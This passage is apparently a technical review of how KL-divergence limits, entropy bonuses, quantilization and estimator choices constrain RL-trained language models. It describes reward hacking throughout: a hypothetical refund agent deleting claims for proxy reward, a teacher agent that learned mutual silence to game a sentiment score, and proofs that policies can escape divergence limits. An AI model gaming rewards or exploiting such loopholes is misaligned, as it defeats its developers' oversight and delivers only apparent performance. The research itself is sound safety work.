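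Entropy fell and then stayed steady in the good runs, but it rose in the over-optimised ones. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the bonus makes reward hacking worse, but the correlation doesn't establish this, since a model drifting into strange text may become more random as a result. They also tried penalising entropy, which prevented over-optimisation in the smaller model but was unstable in the larger one. The two regularisers also treat length differently, since the entropy term is divided by the length of the summary while the KL penalty is summed over all its tokens. The experiment gives good evidence that this bonus is not an adequate substitute for a reference policy, and weaker evidence that it does harm.

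A theoretical reason to expect the failure is that an entropy bonus pulls the model towards a uniform distribution over tokens. Almost every possible sequence of tokens is gibberish, so the bonus pushes the model towards text that the reward model never learned to score.

SimPO, a related method, does work without a reference policy. It trains a model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected replies. Çağatan and Akgün derive its objective from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with a temperature that falls as replies get longer, though the derivation is exact only when the preferred and rejected replies have the same length. They suggest that SimPO works because the fixed data and a required margin between the replies partly replace the reference policy.

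### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Reasoning models have the opposite problem. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, and the entropy of their token choices usually falls to a low level early in training. After this drop, called entropy collapse, the model explores fewer lines of reasoning and may settle on a mediocre one. Collapse can also occur under a KL penalty.

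In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Citing Liu (2025) and Cui and colleagues (2025), they explain that entropy falls when training rewards tokens that are already likely. For example, if a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, raising the first to 95% cuts the entropy from 0.325 to 0.199 nats, while raising the second to 20% increases it to 0.500. Most rewarded tokens are already likely because the model mostly samples likely tokens. In their own analysis, Jin and colleagues found that tokens from above-average answers are the main cause of entropy collapse.

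Small fixed bonuses reduced the collapse, and a weight of 0.002 preserved more entropy than 0.001. A negative weight made the collapse worse. Choosing the weight is difficult because entropy rises quickly if the weight is too large, and the bonus has no effect if it is too small. Jin and colleagues therefore also used an adaptive rule from He and colleagues (2025), with the model's entropy before training as the threshold. While entropy is below the threshold, the rule applies a bonus and raises its weight in fixed steps. Otherwise, it applies no bonus and lowers the weight in steps of the same size.

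Entropy still dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold. The constraint clearly binds, since entropy collapsed without it, but it can't enforce a strict minimum because it reacts only after a violation. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, kept rising and ended higher than in the model trained without the constraint.

Jin and colleagues prevented entropy collapse without any entropy term by raising GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can increase. GRPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20%, until it draws new samples. Before then, a 1% token can only reach 1.2%, while a 90% token can reach 100%. Raising the limit to 28% gave unlikely tokens more room, and entropy increased during training. Making more updates from each batch of samples amplified changes in entropy, whether it was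 rising or falling. Developers who alter these settings can therefore end up with a very different level of entropy, even if they leave the entropy bonus alone.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, show that a model's answers can keep getting less varied after it has learned to answer every training question correctly. They studied a simpler algorithm that reinforces each correct answer it samples. If two answers are equally good, the one that happens to be sampled more often gains probability, so it is sampled even more often. GRPO makes no update when all the sampled answers are correct, so this process doesn't directly apply to it.

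How much the lost entropy matters depends on the purpose. Jin and colleagues found that models with higher entropy gave more varied answers, and that positive entropy bonuses reduced the overconfidence caused by training. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", have higher entropy than others, and that models tend to check and correct themselves when entropy is high. Its method gives extra credit to uncertain tokens, which encourages longer reasoning without directly raising entropy. But Taricco warns that high token entropy need not mean useful exploration, and that low entropy can reflect either justified confidence or premature collapse. Jin and colleagues' measurements support this warning, since the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training was 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.05 on AIME 2025 and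 −0.89 on a programming benchmark.

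## What a limit on divergence from a reference policy rules out

Unlike an entropy target, a limit on divergence from a reference policy can distinguish harmless from harmful variety, provided the reference rarely does harmful things, because moving probability onto actions the reference avoids uses up more of the limit. But it protects less against any single rare event than a reader might expect from the word "limit".

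### What a KL budget allows

Suppose the refund agent can delete a claim, and the system then counts the claim as settled. The agent receives proxy reward for settled claims, so deletion is a form of reward hacking. The reference policy deletes a claim in a fraction q of episodes, and the trained policy does so in a fraction p.

As with deferrals, one part of the KL divergence comes from the change in how often deletions happen:

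d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The other parts are never negative, so a budget of b nats requires d(p, q) ≤ b.

If q is one in a million, a limit of 10 nats allows p to rise to about 76%, and a limit of 1 nat allows about 9.5%. A policy reaches these probabilities by exponentially tilting the reference policy towards deletion.

Making the event rarer under the reference policy lowers the ceilings only a little, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the event's reference probability, q. If q is one in a trillion, the ceilings are still 39% and 4.3%. A 10-nat limit would hold deletions to 1% only if q were about 10⁻⁴³⁷ or smaller. A single long text can be that improbable, but an agent can delete a claim in many ways, and their combined probability is far higher.

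The budget permits deletion rates up to these ceilings, but whether training reaches them depends on the reward. A KL penalty with coefficient β sets no ceiling. Under that penalty, the optimal policy deletes in roughly 76% of episodes if deletion earns only about 15β more reward than the alternatives.

A finite divergence budget rules out an event completely only if the event's probability under the reference policy, q, is exactly zero. A language model used as the reference can't assign a probability of exactly zero, so developers have to block an action they want to rule out outside the network.

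Reporting divergence per token makes it easy to misjudge an episode's total budget, which is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 100 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000. If the reference policy produces an event in one episode in a million, the trained policy can produce it in at most 9.5% of episodes with a budget of 1 nat, and at most 76% with a budget of 10.

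### Capping the probability ratio or the total variation distance

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter limit called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the top 1%. *Embedded Agency* explains the appeal with a heap of apples, only one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples, while optimising as hard as possible might mean choosing from only bad ones.

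A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of actions takes each action at most 100 times as often as the reference policy does. The expected value of any nonnegative measure of harm therefore rises by at most the same factor, whether or not the designers thought of that harm. If the reference policy deletes a claim in one episode in a million, the quantilizer does so in at most one in 10,000. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

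A cap of 100 on the ratio keeps the KL divergence at or below ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, but a KL limit of 4.6 nats doesn't cap the ratio at 100. It would let the probability of the same event rise to 38%. Because KL divergence is an average, a policy can have a very large ratio on one event and stay within the limit if it changes little else.

A third option is to limit the total variation distance. A limit of 0.1 lets a policy move a tenth of its probability anywhere, including to events that the reference never produces. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the best policy under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy reward. This is the worst possible choice if the designers fear those actions.

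The table shows the highest probability that each limit allows:

| Reference probability of the event | KL ≤ 0.1 nats | KL ≤ 1 nat | KL ≤ 10 nats | Ratio ≤ 100 | Total variation ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.47% | 4.3% | 39% | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

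The ratio cap looks by far the best for rare events, but it restricts good discoveries as much as bad ones. If the reference policy finds an excellent solution once in 10,000 attempts, the cap of 100 lets the agent use it at most 1% of the time, whereas a KL budget of 4.6 nats would allow 57%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation for a similar reason, arguing that they restrict planning uniformly and reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

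Developers can enforce a ratio cap without any training. If they draw 100 candidate actions from the reference policy and take the one with the highest score, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as before, because it can only be chosen if it is among the candidates. But the cap applies to each choice separately, so over three choices in a row, a particular sequence can become up to a million times as likely. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to whole policies for multi-step tasks, under the assumption that the unknown costs are independent across rounds.

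The guarantee also depends on how the reward is wrong. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits performance into the explicit reward that the agent receives and an implicit reward that the designers left out. Suppose the implicit reward is never positive, so the explicit reward can only overestimate performance, and the demonstrators lose an average of 0.02 per episode through the implicit reward. A quantilizer that picks from their top 10% then loses at most 0.2 on average, and one that picks from their top 1% loses at most 2.

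If the proxy can also underestimate performance without limit, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, the demonstrators might take one action half the time, with a hidden benefit of 100, and a second action the other half, with a hidden harm of 100. These effects average to zero, but a quantilizer that keeps only the second action loses 100 every time. In this case, only plain imitation still has a guarantee.

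Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate the top-scoring demonstrations. In each task, an ordinary reinforcement learner scored highly on the proxy and badly on the real objective, and the quantilizers did better. The results against plain imitation were mixed. Imitating the top 1% of demonstrations was substantially better than imitating all of them on a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on a car task and on video pinball. Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. It had only 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% was about four games, which may be too few to learn from. A network trained this way only approximates a quantilizer, so the cap on the ratio no longer strictly holds.

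### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL limit bounds how often a rare event happens, but training responds to the event's frequency multiplied by its reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error that can be very large, and examine how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises.

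Suppose that the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. Outcomes that pay more than a million then have a reference probability of 10⁻¹². Raising this to 0.001 costs 0.001 × ln(10⁹) − 0.001, or about 0.02 nats, and adds about 1,000 to the expected proxy reward if each such outcome pays just a million. Rarer outcomes give the same gain for less:

| Proxy reward of the outcome | Reference probability | New probability | KL cost (nats) | Gain in expected proxy reward |
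|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | about 1,000 |
| 100 million | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0002 | about 1,000 |
| 10 billion | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.000003 | about 1,000 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for every heavy-tailed distribution. For any gain and any limit on divergence, however small, some policy achieves the gain within the limit. The result also holds for language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. With an exponential tail, by contrast, where the probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, raising the probability of million-point outcomes to 0.001 would require a divergence of about 1,000 nats.

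When true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't be much better than the reference. Its proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while its true utility stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The word "catastrophic" can mislead, because the theorem shows only that training may not improve true utility. In the first row of the table, 99.9% of episodes are unchanged, so average utility falls noticeably only if the rare outcome is itself a disaster. The KL limit still caps how often the hack occurs, but the hack raises proxy reward more per nat of divergence than real improvement does, so optimisation favours the hack.

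A KL penalty has a more severe version of the same weakness. With heavy-tailed rewards, the sum that normalises the tilted policy is infinite however large β is, so no optimum exists.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit, provided that utility itself is unbounded and light-tailed. This is because the exponential tilting factor, e^((utility + error)/β), splits into a factor for utility and one for error. When the two are independent, the tilt improves utility exactly as it would without any error. For example, if both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and β = 0.5, the optimal policy diverges from the reference policy by 4 nats. Its average utility is 2 and its average error is 2, so half of the apparent gain is real.

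This result depends heavily on independence, which Kwa and colleagues concede real reward models seem to violate. They also show that the result can fail even when the error averages zero at every level of utility. Suppose that errors are normally distributed with a variance of 4 for mediocre outputs, whose utility is between −1 and 1, and are zero for all other outputs. Outputs with very high proxy scores are then nearly all mediocre ones with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average utility back to zero.

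To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, which is closer to how developers use a reward model. The scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did Pythia's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

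Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model, so producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. At least for this model and this search, hacking of that type gains very little reward for the divergence it requires.

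The finding is reassuring but limited, because light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Over-optimisation also occurs with reward models like these, and Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and utility. They conclude that the KL term alone can't explain why training on human preferences has worked as well as it has.

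Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail directly. If no outcome can earn more than 1, an outcome with a probability of 0.001 can add at most 0.001 to the expected reward. This suits a preference score better than a profit. A clipped reward would give an agent that trades shares no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### A reference policy that imitates the trusted one

So far, the reference has been the trusted policy itself. For a language model, the reference is usually a network trained to predict what people write, so it imitates the trusted policy, which is how people write. Cohen and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) show that a policy can be close to the imitation without being close to what people would do.

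KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose that human clerks never delete claims, and that an imitator trained on their work deletes them in one episode in a million. The divergence of the clerks from the imitator is a millionth of a nat, too small for any practical test to detect. An agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by 1 nat can delete claims in 9.5% of episodes, which makes its divergence from the clerks infinite.

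The same property matters when developers train in rounds and use each round's model as the next reference. With a budget of 1 nat per round, the probability of deletion could rise from one in a million to 9.5% after the first round, 68% after the second, and 100% after the third. A single budget of 3 nats, measured from the original reference, would limit it to 26%.

Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator leaves openings in unfamiliar situations. Their ideal imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Each program's starting weight halves with every additional bit of length, and the weights then shift towards the programs that predict well.

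Take any event E that has never happened before, such as the agent receiving its millionth claim. Cohen and colleagues prove that when E occurs, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible proxy reward from then on, at a limited divergence from the imitator. The proof runs as follows:

1. For each program in the imitator's mixture, construct a twin that behaves identically until E happens and pursues maximum reward afterwards.
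2. The twin needs some extra code, to recognise E, compute the reward and search for a good policy. Call its length Δ bits. The twin's starting weight is then at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the twin and the original make the same predictions. No amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of reward-maximising actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximising policy gives it.
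5. Switching to that policy costs at most Δ ln 2 nats, or 0.69 nats per bit of extra code.

The agent uses this much of its divergence budget only once, however long it goes on maximising reward. It can also wait, since copying the imitator until E occurs uses none of the budget. More training data makes little difference, because it only rules out events that have already happened as choices of E. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex over time, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

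The theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 nats is unsafe, because 10 nats covers only about 14 bits, and even a 100-byte program would require up to 555 nats. The theorem matters more for budgets that grow with use. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token accumulates 555 nats after about 55,000 tokens, while the divergence needed to switch stays the same. A fixed lifetime budget avoids this problem but becomes very restrictive for an agent that runs for months.

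### Silent teachers

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and unmodified Mixtral plays the student. After each student reply, a separate model scores how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and that score is the agent's reward. The conversation ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. Mixtral is also the reference policy for the teacher.

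They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't tune it. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became insignificant, or the penalty was so large that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a hard divergence budget into the network. At each token, the agent chooses what share of its remaining budget to use, and the program mixes the agent's preferred distribution with Mixtral's to match that amount. The agent can't exceed its budget, so the experiment tests how the agent uses it.

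With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and short turns leave room for more replies. The teacher diverged heavily from Mixtral at the start to establish a pattern of mutual silence. After that, staying silent added almost no divergence, because Mixtral assigns high probability to a repeated pattern continuing. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which added divergence only once and made room for still more replies. A limit of 10 nats was too low for all of this, but the teacher used nearly all 10 to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

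GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| The 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The divergence budget clearly binds, since doubling it changes the behaviour a lot, in the direction the designers would least want. An old model judges teaching poorly, but it can easily tell a conversation from a row of blank lines.

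The researchers also extended the conversations from 256 to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, which halves the average divergence per token. The share of silent replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent, although the longer conversations should have looked more normal if the average per token were the right measure. A 20-nat budget over 512 tokens has the same average as a 10-nat budget over 256, about 0.04 nats per token, but the agent with the 20-nat budget switches to silence more completely. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

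Their claim that the agent has moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral rests on a rough estimate. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly fails to answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They are probably right, but nobody counted how often this happens. They also ran only three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

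The experiment supports part of the theory, since an agent used a modest budget to redirect an imitator into silence, a simple behaviour that people would rarely show. But the theorem concerns behaviours that are simple because a short program can search for the highest reward, and silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to show the full failure. They also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, since no computer can run it, but defend it as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction. They argue that a problem there should worry anyone building predictors that are getting more careful and open-minded.

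### An imitator that asks for help

The failure comes from an imitator that gives some probability to anything it can't exclude. Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had developed in 2022. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose that two models of a clerk remain plausible:

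| | Approve | Reject | Delete | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.89 |

The missing 0.11 is the probability of asking a person what to do. If the true description of the clerk is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the clerk does. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the clerk, so an agent that stays within a divergence budget for the imitator also stays within it for the clerk. If the clerk would never delete a claim, neither will any agent with a finite budget. Cohen and colleagues describe this change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

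The guarantee is strong, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic set of models. A small collection of trained networks could stand in for the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because all of the networks might fail to account for the same possibility. The true model also has to stay in the set with high probability, which requires a cutoff smaller than its starting weight. That weight is tiny for a model of anything as complicated as a person, so the set has to be very broad, and the models in a broad set often disagree.

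Requests for help become rarer with time. The earlier work proved that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over an infinite lifetime. That still allows many requests. For example, a probability equal to one over the square root of the number of decisions so far would satisfy this condition and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million decisions.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another points out that curing malaria might take many steps no person would think of, although people could recognise the result as good. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect the system to be safe from the worst outcomes and "decently-superhuman", but not to perform as well as possible.

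Ebtekar and Cohen (2026, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*) try to keep more of the benefit by changing the agent's beliefs about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible that an action could bring a very large loss. Once it regularly receives high rewards, it has little to gain from an untried scheme and much to lose. When its predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes control. They prove that the agent's average performance catches up with that of its best mentor, and that it never brings about a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. At least for an ideal Bayesian agent, this closes the loophole used in the earlier theorem without limiting KL divergence.

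## How the divergence penalty is computed in training

A KL penalty has the effects described so far only if the training code applies the divergence in the formula. Training code for language models often applies something else, because nobody can calculate the divergence over whole outputs exactly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so developers estimate the divergence from replies sampled from the model.

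### Three estimators

John Schulman described the three common estimators in 2020. For an output x sampled from the policy π, with reference policy Q, they are:

- k1 = ln(π(x)/Q(x))
- k2 = ½ (ln(π(x)/Q(x)))²
- k3 = Q(x)/π(x) − 1 + ln(π(x)/Q(x))

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of D(π‖Q), so its average is right, but single values can be negative. k2 is never negative, but its average is generally wrong. k3 adds Q(x)/π(x) − 1 to k1. This extra term averages to zero over samples from the policy, so the average stays right, and it also keeps every single value at zero or above.

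Suppose the refund agent's reference policy defers on 20% of claims and its current policy defers on 50%:

| Sampled action | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.916 | 0.420 | 0.316 |
| Decide | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.470 | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Average | | | 0.223 | 0.265 | 0.223 |

The true divergence is 0.223 nats. k1 and k3 both average to this value, but k3 varies much less between samples, so it is better for monitoring a training run. It may not be better for the penalty, because an estimator with the correct average can still have the wrong gradient. Training updates the policy by following the gradient, which is the rate at which the objective changes with each of the network's parameters.

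### In the reward or in the loss

Developers include the estimate in either the reward or the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In early systems trained on human preferences, they subtracted it from the reward as a fixed number for each sample. GRPO popularised adding it to the loss and letting the software differentiate it.

Let s(x) be the gradient of ln π(x). The average of s(x) over samples from the policy is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1. The gradient of D(π‖Q) is the average of k1·s(x).

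When the estimate is in the reward, reinforcement learning multiplies it by s(x) and averages the result. This average is exactly the gradient of D(π‖Q) for k1, but for k3 it is that gradient minus the gradient of D(Q‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction.

When the estimate is in the loss, the software differentiates the formula at the sampled outputs and ignores the fact that changing the policy also changes which outputs come up. The results are:

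- The derivative of k1 is s(x), which averages to zero. The penalty has no effect on average, whatever its coefficient.
- The derivative of k2 is k1·s(x), so k2 has the right gradient in spite of its wrong average.
- The derivative of k3 is (1 − Q(x)/π(x))·s(x), which averages to the gradient of D(Q‖π).

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results for the loss. In the refund example, the divergence rises by 1.386 nats per unit increase in the probability of deferring, and the code should penalise deferral at that rate. The rates it actually applies are:

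| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.386 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.309 | 1.386 |
| k3 | 0.186 | 1.200 |

Putting k3 in the reward can reduce the penalty to 13% of its correct strength, or even reverse its sign. For example, if the reference defers on 20% of claims and the policy defers on 90%, k3 is 0.73 for deferring and 4.92 for deciding. The policy then learns to avoid deciding, which takes it further from the reference. In this example, the penalty pushes the wrong way when the policy's deferral rate is above about 66%.

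k3 in the loss does pull the policy towards the reference, but it changes the target distribution. If deferring earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.721, the intended optimum defers on 50% of claims and the optimum under D(Q‖π) defers on 54%. The gap widens when the penalty is weak. At a β of 0.1, the intended optimum decides about one claim in 5,500, while the other still decides about one in 13, because D(Q‖π) heavily penalises a policy for giving up something that the reference does often. A developer who worked out β from the exponential-tilting formula would get the wrong rate.

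Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects differentiate the estimate incorrectly, and that some also ignore the order in which a model writes its tokens. The order matters because each token can affect the divergence of the tokens after it. Suppose one opening word leads to a passage where the policy matches the reference, and another leads to one where it diverges by 2 nats. The full gradient makes the second opening less likely. A loss that treats each token separately compares only the probabilities of the opening words and misses the 2 nats that follow. k2 has the same problem when the code squares the log-ratio token by token. Putting k1 in the reward avoids the problem if the code sums it over the rest of the reply.

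Most of this literature calls D(π‖Q) the reverse KL and D(Q‖π) the forward KL, but *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses "reverse" for D(Q‖π). When comparing papers, the order of the two distributions is therefore a more reliable guide than the name.

### Effects on trained models

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tests these predictions on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained both with penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems.

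With k1 in the loss, the Qwen runs that stayed stable performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as the mathematics predicts. Training became unstable for Qwen at some of the larger coefficients and for Llama at every coefficient except 0.1. The researchers suggest that the term adds noise even though its average effect is zero. When they made four updates from each batch of samples instead of one, every Qwen run with this penalty collapsed. After the first update, the samples no longer come from the current policy, so the derivatives stop cancelling and minimising k1 makes the sampled replies less probable. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* reports a similar failure in diffusion models. With k1 in the loss, the estimated divergence fell below zero, which is impossible for the true value, and the gradients kept growing, whereas both stayed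 steady with k2.

k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient, in both models. k3 in the loss was stable, but k1 in the reward gave better results on all five tests. The table shows its average relative advantage over k3 in the loss at a β of 0.05:

| Model | Two mathematics tests | Three college science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

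The researchers conclude that the correct gradient should be the default. The instability results support this well, but the accuracy results are weaker evidence because the same β doesn't constrain the policy equally in the two directions. Accuracy fell as β rose, so k3 in the loss may have scored lower partly because it held the models closer to the reference. D(Q‖π) stayed lower in those runs, which is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers say that the lower divergence doesn't directly explain the difference in accuracy. A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each method until both reached the same divergence.

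Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient for k3 (in the refund example, 0.186 and 1.200 add up to 1.386). In experiments with a β of 0.1, every version with a correct gradient did better than k3 in the loss alone. On mathematics, k1 in the reward did best, and on the science tests, k3 in both the reward and the loss did best.

### A missing weight in GRPO

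All of this assumes that the samples come from the current policy, but developers usually make several updates from one batch, or train on slightly older replies while other machines generate new ones. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO's penalty doesn't correct for this. Each k3 value needs an importance weight, which is the output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

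Suppose the refund agent's samples come from an older policy that defers on 20% of claims, while the current policy defers on 50%. The unweighted average of k3 is then 0.167 nats, a quarter below the true divergence of 0.223. Weighting deferrals by 2.5 and decisions by 0.625 corrects the average to 0.223.

Differentiating the weight along with k3 also corrects the direction of the penalty, so the average gradient is again that of D(π‖Q). This works even on fresh samples, where every weight equals 1, because the weight still changes when the policy changes. DeepSeek adopted a weighted k3 penalty for its V3.2 model. For whole replies, weighting each token separately still leaves out the effect of early tokens on later ones.

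Zhang and colleagues report that their full method beat DAPO, a strong open training recipe, by up to 6 points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics problems. Their method also changes the clipping and updates the reference during training, so the gain doesn't measure how much the missing weight matters.

### Limits on each update

Training can compare the current policy with two others. The KL penalty compares it with the reference policy, which may be months old, and an update limit compares it with the policy that generated the latest batch of samples, which may be minutes old. The update limit is meant to keep training stable, because a batch gives reliable information only about policies close to the one that produced it.

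Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), introduced in 2015, directly limits the KL divergence between successive policies. In 2017, PPO replaced this limit with clipping, which takes less computation and which GRPO also uses. Clipping stops reinforcing a sampled action once its probability has risen by a set fraction, often 20%, and stops discouraging an action after a similar fall.

Clipping doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays in this range. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, explain that every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so clipping doesn't limit the first step, whose size depends on the optimiser's settings. Once an action's ratio is outside the range, clipping removes the incentive to move it further but doesn't bring it back. When they trained a simulated humanoid robot, the largest ratios consistently exceeded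 PPO's nominal limit, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small.

They then compared standard PPO with a version that kept the clipping but dropped several details of the usual code, such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate. The divergence per update rose during training in the stripped-down version but peaked about halfway through and then fell in standard PPO, so clipping alone did not determine how far the policy moved.

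With language models, the ratio is also a poor measure of change. The total variation distance between two policies is half the average of |ratio − 1| over all tokens, but PPO checks only the token that the model happened to sample. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compare two changes:

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Outside a 20% limit? |
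|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 0.001 | 100 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | No |

Clipping blocks the first change and allows the second, which moves about 190 times as much probability. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that noise in this one-token check can stop useful updates too early.

Qi and colleagues propose DPPO, which blocks an update when it would move the policy further away and the estimated divergence at that token is already above a threshold. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, but it can miss large changes among the other tokens. If the sampled token keeps a probability of 0.2 while the other 0.8 moves from one unsampled token to another, the estimate is zero but the true divergence is 0.8. Such cases may be uncommon, since an estimate that also tracked the 20 most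 likely tokens performed about the same in training.

A stability test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable training method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no update limit eventually collapsed, even at a very low learning rate, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. In a search for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse, it was enough to block updates from below-average answers once a sampled token's probability had fallen by 0.5 or more. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. The updates blocked at the 0.5 threshold were at most 0.5% of the total.

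The choice of comparison policy also mattered. Large systems generate replies with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Many open-source implementations recompute the old policy's probabilities in the training program and measure the update from those. When Qi and colleagues measured DPPO's limit from the recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else, the mismatch between the programs grew and training collapsed.

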